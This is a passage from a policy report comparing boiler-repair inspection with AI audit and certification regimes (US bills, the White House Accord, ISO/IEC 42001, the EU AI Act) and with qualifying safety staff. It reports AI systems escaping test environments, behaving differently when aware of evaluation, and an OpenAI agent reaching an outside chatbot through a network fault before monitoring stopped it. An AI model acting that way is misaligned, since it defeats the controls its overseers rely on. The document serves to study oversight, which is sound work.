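The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would combine Illinois's compulsory audit with official approval of the auditor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would license IVOs. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain an IVO within a year of the law's passage and undergo an audit every six months.

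The draft goes beyond Illinois by covering whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. An IVO would check that the developer followed its framework, and then assess whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A vague promise about precautions would no longer help the developer in the example, because the IVO could find the precautions inadequate even if they broke no promise.

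The definition of "acceptable" is hard to apply. It requires safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $10 billion in benefits and that the worst accident would cost $1 trillion. One puts the chance of that accident at 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, and passes the model. The other puts it at 1 in 50, an expected loss of $20 billion, and fails it. Nobody has the accident records needed to show which verifier is right. A boiler inspector doesn't have this problem, because the construction code specifies how thick the steel must be and the inspector can measure it with a gauge.

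The draft partly deals with this by requiring each IVO to submit its proposed tests and methods with its licence application. The Center could license the applicant only after finding every element of the plan adequate. It would also have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. This last condition gives a verifier more to lose from a careless approval than a boiler inspection agency has under the National Board's R-1 form, which disclaims liability for the inspection.

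The draft requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but that would be hard to achieve. Each developer would hire its own IVO, and only a few companies would be large enough to need one, so an IVO with no other business would depend on them for its income. The draft leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest and funding to later regulations.

The draft would let the Center order extra audits after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, or to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. These audits could work like the rechecks in Gujarat, but only if a different verifier did them, which the draft does not expressly require.

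#### What happens after a federal audit

The IVO would send its report directly to the Center, so the developer could not edit it first. The Center could also see the unredacted supporting material. The federal draft exempts the reports from public records requests and does not require their publication, whereas Illinois lets the public read a version that the developer has edited.

The developer would then have 30 days to tell the Center what it had done, or intended to do, about the recommended corrections, and would have to include the IVO's signed opinion on whether this was enough. This would make it hard for a developer to ignore the IVO in secret, but the draft leaves the Center to decide by regulation when corrective action is compulsory.

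The penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. Refusing an IVO access to records or systems could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. If an IVO found that a developer's failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the attorney general. The developer in the example would also have to report the escape within 15 days, because the draft counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt.

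The draft would also override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could displace the Illinois audit. The Center's authority would end three years after the law passed unless Congress renewed it. With the first audits due after a year, the IVOs, a new profession, would have only about five rounds in which to agree on their methods.

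In July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from the same framework (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill separates the two jobs that the draft gave to the IVO. According to BillTrack50, large developers would need a yearly independent audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, and only very large ones would need a licensed IVO to keep assessing whether their safeguards are adequate.

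According to PolicyRisk, the thresholds cover the previous 36 months. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would therefore have an auditor to check that it kept its promises, but would not need a licensed verifier to judge whether those promises were good. This would reserve scarce experts for the biggest companies, but it would also let a smaller company pass its audits with a weak framework, as in Illinois.

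The bill was still with House committees in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

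According to Mascellino, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
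- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved, including the external auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The board committee is the best idea in the accord, because an auditor who reports only to the managers responsible for a fault has to rely on them to pass the report on, and they may not. The National Board applies the same principle to refineries that inspect their own equipment.

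The external check is much less clear. An auditor usually examines a company's records and procedures, while an evaluator tests a model. In the example, an auditor might read the network settings and the incident log, and an evaluator might put a model in the test environment and see whether it could get out. Both would be useful, but the accord accepts either, so a company could choose whichever it found more comfortable.

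Mascellino mentions no qualifications for the auditor, no rule about who pays, no interval between audits, and no duty to publish the results or show them to the government. The companies could settle some of this themselves, since they also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until they do, a company choosing its auditor can't ask candidates how they would test against a shared standard, and it may prefer one with low expectations.

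The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter a lot to a business that depends on government contracts or export licences. Its customers would have no right to see an audit, and no court could order one under the accord.

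Even so, the accord could have an effect sooner than any of the laws. The Illinois audits start in 2028 and the federal bills may never pass, but the six companies can hire their auditors without waiting for a law. If those auditors develop workable methods, legislators could later write them into law, a possibility the accord mentions. ASME's first boiler code also began as a private standard before states made it compulsory.

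### The auditor and the boiler inspector

The contractor repairing the hospital boiler pays for its inspection, just as an AI developer in Illinois will pay for its audit. But the boiler inspector also answers to the National Board, which issues the inspector's commission and can revoke it, which would end the inspector's career in repair work. No equivalent body can disqualify an Illinois auditor who writes a careless report, though the auditor risks a bad reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

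California and the federal draft would each provide such a body, though only for organisations. If one boiler inspector at a good agency accepts bad repairs, the National Board can remove that person without acting against the agency. A government that could act only against a whole IVO might hesitate, especially if only three or four IVOs existed and every large developer needed one. The federal draft would require the IVO's lead partner to sign each report and certify its accuracy, and Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature and a list of everyone who worked on the audit. Those names would at least help a regulator trace a pattern of bad audits to a person.

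The boiler inspector also acts earlier than an AI auditor would. The contractor cannot properly stamp the hospital boiler until the inspector has accepted the repair, unless it is a routine job that needs no stamp. None of the American AI rules requires an auditor to sign off before a model is released. An Illinois developer could release several models between audits, and the auditor would examine the procedures that produced them after people had begun to use them. A six-monthly federal audit would shorten the delay, but it would still follow the release.

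The industry's impatience is one reason for this. Another is that an auditor asked to accept or reject a new model would have no code comparable to the published one a boiler inspector uses to judge a finished repair. The auditor might also need months to learn enough about the company to give a useful opinion. Reviewing the company regularly is more realistic, but it has the weakness that appeared at Loy-Lange, where a certified company made one bad decision about one vessel. A yearly auditor who samples a developer's tests could easily miss the one with the open internet connection.

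None of these instruments certifies that a developer or a model is safe. In Illinois the lead auditor's signature certifies the results of the audit, and the developer receives a report. California will designate and register auditors, but its approval does not cover the companies they audit. The federal draft comes closest to certifying the developer, because the IVO would have to give an opinion on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Losing an R certificate stops a repair company from working, but under the draft a bad opinion would not automatically stop a developer. The accord requires neither a certificate nor a published report.

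A report can include useful details that are missing from a certificate, which shows only whether the company passed. For example, an auditor can report that a developer properly isolated eleven of its twelve test environments. TÜV's auditors knew for years about faults in PIP's sterilisation and complaint handling, but surgeons and patients saw only that the implants still carried the CE mark. Under the Illinois rules, outsiders could have read about serious faults like these, unless PIP had found grounds to redact them.

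## ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act: certifying an AI quality system

A developer that does well in an audit under the American rules gets a favourable report but no certificate. It can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The European Union's AI Act will require companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to run a quality system, and for some products an outside body must examine both the quality system and the product.

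### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply for certification, according to DQS's *ISO 42001 Explained*. A bank that uses a customer-service chatbot and the developer that trained the chatbot's model can therefore both hold certificates under the same standard.

*What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) groups the requirements under seven headings: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. The company decides which of its activities the system covers, and senior managers set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks of the company's AI, including its effects on people outside the company. iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the standard, also lists internal audits, management reviews and corrective action after a nonconformity. Most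 of these requirements would be familiar to someone who reviews boiler repair companies for certification.

An annex adds 38 controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as data, testing and suppliers. The company chooses those that suit its risks and explains in writing why it left out the others.

Unlike the boiler rules, ISO/IEC 42001 has no accompanying technical code. The company sets most of its own targets, and the auditor checks whether it has a sensible process for setting them and follows that process.

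### What an auditor checks

One control covers verification and validation, the tests that show whether an AI system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The company must define and document these tests and set criteria for using them.

Suppose a developer's procedure is to send each new model 500 requests for help with biological weapons, and to release the model only if it refuses at least 95% of them. An auditor could pick a recent release, ask for the test record, and check that staff ran the test, that the model refused at least 475 requests, and that the right manager approved the release. If the record were missing, the auditor would report a nonconformity.

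The model could still have answered 25 of the requests, and one good answer might be enough to help somebody make a weapon. The auditor might object if the company's own risk assessment called for a stricter limit, but the standard itself doesn't set a limit. Nor does it require the auditor to write new requests or try to trick the model into answering. A developer with complete paperwork could therefore pass the audit even if its model was dangerous. A welder's employer can't set its own limit, because ASME sets the pass mark for the bend test.

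### How certification works

The first certification audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a document review and typically takes only a day or two, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. The auditor reviews the scope, policy, main roles and choice of controls, then reports any problems the company should deal with before stage 2, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. Boiler reviewers likewise point out deficiencies in time for the company to correct them.

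In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that the management system operates as described. Ireland's national certifier, NSAI, bases the length of this stage on the number of staff involved in developing and running the AI, then adjusts it for the company and its AI systems. That method could underestimate the time needed at a frontier developer, where a small team can build a very complicated system.

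The certificate lasts three years, and the company needs annual audits to keep it (Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*). These surveillance audits are usually shorter than the initial audit and cover only part of the system. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the repair inspector, who sees a boiler company's work between reviews, so the annual audit matters more.

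Certifiers already had to follow a general standard for auditing management systems, but it wasn't written for AI. ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, as adding requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The new standard covers how certifiers choose audit teams, calculate audit time and suspend certificates, and includes a certificate template (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025)). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market.

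National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. But a developer can choose among competing certifiers and pays the one it picks, much as factories in Gujarat chose their pollution auditors. A boiler repair company can choose its inspection agency, but only the National Board can issue its R certificate, so the company can't apply to a more lenient certifier.

### Frontier developers with certificates

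Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and called itself one of the first frontier AI labs to get one. Schellman, an accredited American certifier, issued it about six months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

A certificate's scope shows which activities the auditor examined, and a company can leave activities out. In November 2024, Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four named services, including Bedrock, which offers customers models from Amazon and other developers. A certificate for such a service provides little information about how those other developers trained their models.

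Anthropic's help article *What Certifications has Anthropic obtained?* lists the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to a different article. It doesn't give the certificate's scope. Customers can request the compliance documents through the company's Trust Portal to check whether the certificate covers the training and testing of new models.

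The certificate's scope would matter after an accident like the ones in which Claude models got out of a test environment. If the certificate covers testing, the next auditor could ask whether Anthropic found the cause and changed its procedures. If it covers only the finished products, the auditor might never look at the test environment. Even if testing is covered, a well-documented correction would probably be enough for Anthropic to keep the certificate.

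### The quality system in the AI Act

The AI Act has two groups of high-risk systems. One consists of systems for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The other consists of systems that are themselves products, or perform a safety function in products, that already need outside safety checks under EU law, such as many medical devices.

Article 17 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to have a documented quality system. BSI lists what this covers, including design, data management, testing, risk management, monitoring after sale and control of changes. The company must also set out the responsibilities of its managers and other staff.

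Article 17 resembles the boiler rules more than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it requires a quality system that ensures products meet legal requirements. The Act has rules on accuracy, cybersecurity, human oversight and training data, but many of them are general. For example, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves a lot of room for argument.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality-system rule in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the very smallest companies.

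### When an outsider must check

Consider a company that sells software for picking out wanted people in a crowd from camera images. Under the procedure in Annex VII of the Act, it applies to a notified body, the same type of organisation that certified PIP's implants. The check then has several parts:

- The notified body assesses the company's quality system against Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation of each AI system, and can get access to the training and test data where it needs them.
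- If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort it can ask for access to the trained model.
- If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for that system, valid for up to four years. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the system before it applies again.
- The notified body audits the quality system periodically and may test the product again during these visits.

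This is more like boiler repair than any other AI rule discussed so far, because outsiders check both the organisation and its work. But the notified body approves only the design, and the company can then sell any number of copies. That is more reasonable for software than it was for breast implants, because copies of a program are identical, while PIP could fill each implant with a different gel. A customer with poor cameras may still get much worse results than the notified body saw.

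Most Annex III uses don't need this outside check. A company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own quality system and technical documentation, then declares that both comply. The Omnibus confirms that, within Annex III, the categories for designating notified bodies currently cover only biometric systems used for remote identification, sorting people by physical characteristics, or emotion recognition.

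The Act's preamble justifies limiting outside certification in the initial phase partly because certifiers have limited experience with risks of this kind. That caution is fair, because an inexperienced certifier can approve a bad system and make customers trust it more. But job applicants then have to rely on the software company's own judgement until a regulator investigates.

Even a biometrics company can assess itself if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has recognised for use with a law. For AI in regulated products, a company follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The Omnibus adds an assessment of the Article 17 quality system to that procedure. It also lets some existing notified bodies start assessing AI before they have a separate designation under the AI Act, though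 they must apply for one by 28 January 2028.

### Later dates and one finished standard

No company has to follow Article 17 yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

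Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, human oversight and quality systems, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then a second in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

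The draft quality-system standard, prEN 18286, came out for consultation on 30 October 2025. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes it as translating Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission gave it official recognition on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). Authorities must now presume that a company following the standard meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

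CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything", because the other standards are still in development. A company now has an agreed description of a good quality system, but no agreed way yet to show that its product is accurate enough. The biometrics company also can't use the self-assessment option without the other standards, so it will need a notified body unless they are available by December 2027.

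A company can't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to claim the legal presumption that comes with EN 18286. European standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 too, and a Slovenian edition came out in May 2026 (iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026)), but as of October EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard with official recognition. Much of the paperwork for the ISO certificate would probably still be useful.

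### General-purpose models

Supplying a general-purpose model does not by itself bring a developer under Article 17. The Act sets separate duties for providers of these models, and those duties don't involve a notified body or a certificate. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, its provider must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

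The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to carry out these duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that summer, while Meta refused. A company that signs the safety part must write a safety framework and send it, along with a report on each new model, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code generally calls for independent outsiders to help evaluate the model, except when a similar model has proved safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

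Some of the Code is about the organisation. Under Commitment 8, a developer must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this allocation as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification and offers a detailed checklist. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The boiler manual's statement of authority has the same purpose, but the Code is more practical about resources, since a safety team with authority still needs computing power to test a model.

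Following the Code gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard. The developer can use the Code to show how it complies with the Act, but the authorities don't have to presume that it does. The Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

Its main advantage over a certificate is that a regulator with enforcement powers receives the documents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the $1 million limit for a first violation in Illinois. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw one.

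On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first test of these powers. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). An ISO auditor could have asked about the same incidents, but only the Commission could have fined the companies.

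### How close they come to the R certificate

| | Limits of scope | Demonstration on real work | Outside acceptance of each job | Mark on the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R certificate | Repairs or alterations, in the shop or the field | A current job, or a mock-up if there is none | Yes, with lighter rules for routine repairs | R stamp, except on routine repairs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Activities that the company chooses | Records and observation of current work | No | None |
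| AI Act, notified body (Annex VII) | Listed AI systems | Documentation and, if needed, tests of the product | Yes, for each system but not each copy | CE mark with the notified body's number |
| AI Act, self-assessment | Each system's intended purpose | None for an outsider | No | CE mark |
| Code of Practice | Models with systemic risk | Evaluations and a report on each model | No | None |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification resembles the National Board's review of a company, but it has no equivalent of the inspector, the repair code or the legal ban on working uncertified. It can show a customer that a developer assigns responsibilities and keeps records. It would be a poor basis for a licence unless the government set the scope of certification, because a developer could certify its sales platform and leave out the laboratory where it trains its models.

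Annex VII is the closest match to the R certificate, though it requires more of the outside assessor in one respect. A notified body that doubts a company's tests has to run its own, whereas the boiler inspector at Loy-Lange could accept the patch without measuring the steel beside it. But the Annex VII procedure works best for a product with a defined purpose, such as recognising faces. It would apply to a frontier developer only if the company sold its own biometric system, and it would cover only that system. A developer that supplies a model for another company's high-risk product must agree in writing to give that company the information and technical access it needs.

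The Code of Practice covers the right companies and models, but nobody outside the developer has to accept a model before release. The AI Office could act like an inspector by reading each model's report promptly and objecting before customers start to use the model. However, the Code lets developers submit the report as late as the day of release, or sometimes a little later, so the office may have no time to object.

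The CE mark could also mislead customers, because it will appear both on hiring software that only its maker has assessed and on face-recognition software that a notified body has examined. The visible difference is the notified body's four-digit number beside the mark on the face-recognition software, and few buyers will know to look for it. An R stamp is easier to interpret, because a company may apply it only after an inspector has accepted the repair.

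## Testing and naming the individuals who do safety work at AI developers

Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a CE mark shows who tested an AI system. An inspector of a repaired boiler, by contrast, can use the mark beside a weld to find out who made the weld and whether that person had passed a test. This works because one person makes each weld, following a written procedure and using a skill that an examiner can test, and the contractor can trace the result.

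Three kinds of work at an AI developer might be similar enough for the same treatment. One is running a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack. Another is writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The last is approving a change to a model already in use.

| Work | One person's task | Known procedure | Test of skill | Traceable result |
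|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding a boiler plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running an evaluation | Parts of it | For some tests | Possible | If the developer records who did what |
| Writing a safety case | Single claims, perhaps | Still in development | Hard to design | If each claim has a named author |
| Approving a live change | Yes | The developer's own | Possible | Yes, with a good change log |

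### Running an evaluation

Evaluations take skill because a model may fail a task it could have done with better instructions or tools. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice network, and it fails every time. A colleague then gives the same model a place to keep notes and lets it retry, and it gets in on four of ten attempts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time attempt to draw out an ability as a lower bound on what the model can do.

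A developer could test evaluators by giving them a model with several hidden abilities and counting how many they find. The test would be fair because the examiner would know the right answer in advance. The developer could also record who ran each real evaluation, with which tools and on which version of the model. If customers later discovered an ability that the evaluation had missed, the developer could check whether the same person had missed abilities in other models, or whether everyone using that method had.

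Many evaluations are too large for one person. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. An evaluation team could still record who did which part, just as several welders can work on one boiler, each with a different mark.

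The final decision is harder to assign to anyone. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a danger level, then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same results, and they have no equivalent of a bend test to settle the disagreement.

The methods also go out of date quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A qualification based on the 2023 methods would have been of little use by then.

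### Writing a safety case

Writing a safety case is the kind of safety work least like welding, because an examiner has no settled procedure to test the author against. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). But it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework for them.

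Developers can still divide a safety case into parts. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic could put a name beside each claim so that readers would know whom to question.

Safety case authors would be much harder to test. Some of their claims are that an outcome is "somewhat unlikely", and a single catastrophe, or the absence of one, is weak evidence of whether that wording was right. An examiner could plant errors in an old safety case and see whether a candidate found them, but this would test reading more than judgement. Writing a safety case is more like doing an engineer's design calculations than welding, and engineers are held personally responsible through a different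 system, the professional licence.

### The change to Grok's prompt

Approving a change to a live system is the safety task most like a weld. One person can make the change in minutes, and ordinary software records who made it and when. A mistake by xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, shows the uses and limits of such a record.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the system prompt for the version of Grok that answers users on the social network X, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company called the edit unauthorised and admitted that whoever made it had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

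The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without a review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms that xAI published the prompts.

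Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted that xAI didn't disclose who had changed Grok's system prompt. The public didn't necessarily need the name, since a boiler's repair report doesn't name the welder either. More importantly, a boiler inspector can ask to see the contractor's records, while nobody outside xAI had a similar right to check whether the company had identified the right person or whether a manager had asked for the edit.

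xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources. A second breach within three months suggests that the company's controls were at fault as well as its employees. A test of skill would not have helped much in either case, because the person evidently knew how to edit a prompt. The company needed a system that rejected any edit without a second person's approval.

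Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad instruction but doesn't stop anyone from writing one. Later in 2025, xAI reversed other prompt changes after Grok gave racist responses, The Decoder reported. A boiler contractor can't remove a bad weld so easily, which is one reason to inspect welds before use. AI developers can accept somewhat lighter checks on a change they can undo in minutes, as long as someone is watching for trouble.

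### Who signs now

Developers' safety frameworks give some people a formal role in approving models. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan would replace Sam McCandlish as its Responsible Scaling Officer (*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*). Under the updated policy, staff who thought a new model was well below a danger threshold had to argue for that conclusion in a capability report. The officer and the chief executive then made the final decision.

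Anthropic has since built its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) around periodic risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers. Anthropic says a change in April 2026 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors, request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This gives people other than the company's managers some say in who checks the work.

OpenAI relies more on committees. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders approve or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. The company's newer governance framework makes one legal entity responsible for complying with California's law and another for the EU's Code of Practice. It lists officers by job title, as a boiler contractor's quality manual does, and names no individuals.

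One of those titles is Head of Preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, the duties included running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. The same person would therefore help decide both the thresholds and whether a model stayed within them, whereas a welder's employer has no say over the pass mark for the welder's test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company protects against dangerous models from training to release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that these reviews cover both the model and its safeguards.

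The move to staff use matters because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff get access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily the company can monitor it. One method is to replay records of real work by Codex, its coding agent, and see what the new model does. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a system card. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

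These reviews resemble the hold points in a boiler repair, but OpenAI's own leaders make up its Safety Advisory Group, whereas the boiler inspector usually works for another organisation.

System cards would be a natural place for personal marks. A list of contributors credits people, but it doesn't show who ran a particular test or who decided the result was good enough. To show this, a developer would need to record a name for each result, at least in a file that an auditor could open.

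A related problem is that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, can't publish findings based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and argues that the wider arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's report could therefore omit an engineer's accurate claim that a test was rushed. However, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

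### The licence that few software engineers wanted

American states license professional engineers, who can then take legal responsibility for designs that affect the public. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers. In 2006 it stopped letting applicants qualify on experience alone, but there was no software exam until 2013, so applicants in between had to take an exam in another branch of engineering (National Society of Professional Engineers, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018).

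The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Texas licensing board and two bodies linked to the electrical engineers' association IEEE developed the new licensing exam for software engineers. They argued that licensing software engineers mattered for public health, safety and welfare. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs the licensing exams, agreed to develop it after ten state boards sent letters of support, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*.

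Only 81 candidates took the software engineering licensing exam in its first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 37 for agricultural and biological engineering. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row, and it discontinued this one after April 2019.

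The exam's difficulty doesn't seem to have been the main problem. NCEES figures show that 63% of the 16 first-time candidates passed at one sitting, about the same as in several other subjects. Tim Miller, NCEES's director of exam services, offered two explanations: few software graduates were taking the general engineering exam that comes first, and people have little reason to take an exam if the state boards don't regulate the profession. IEEE-USA InSight also called the general exam an obstacle, because many competent software engineers had not studied the engineering subjects in it.

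The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, had opposed licensing since 1999 because it thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. Its objection is stronger for AI safety, where methods that evaluators learned three years ago may already be obsolete. But the exam's failure doesn't show whether licensed engineers would have written better software, because too few people got the licence.

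A voluntary national exam for AI evaluators would probably fail for the same reasons, and there are fewer possible candidates. ASME's approach to welders looks more practical because the test is compulsory and covers only a particular kind of work.

ISACA, a professional body for information-technology auditors, already offers a personal credential for auditing AI, called Advanced in AI Audit, to people with certain audit qualifications. Its multiple-choice exam can test whether candidates know what to look for in a company's records, but not whether they can draw out a model's hidden abilities. Illinois requires its lead auditors to sign their reports, and could also ask for a practical test.

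### When the worker is an AI agent

AI agents now write most of the code at leading developers, so no person fills the welder's role in much of the work. A developer could qualify the agent, the person who supervises it, or the procedure that both follow.

Each welder needs a separate test, but one test can cover thousands of copies of an AI model because the copies are identical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes something close to a skill test for an automated system that looks for ways past the company's safeguards. Anthropic wanted the system to match or exceed the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses. It compared the two on its safeguards against biological weapons, using the outsiders' results from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October.

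That is a good standard because the outsiders who produced the results were not trying to make the system look good. But Anthropic judged the comparison.

A test of an AI agent's behaviour is less reliable than a test of a welder. Apollo Research and OpenAI have shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. Welders presumably also take more care when an examiner is watching, but an inspector can still find a bad weld they make later. An agent may also find a way around its controls that nobody thought to test.

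日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company's control system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so in a similar case most of the delay would come from a person deciding whether to give the order.

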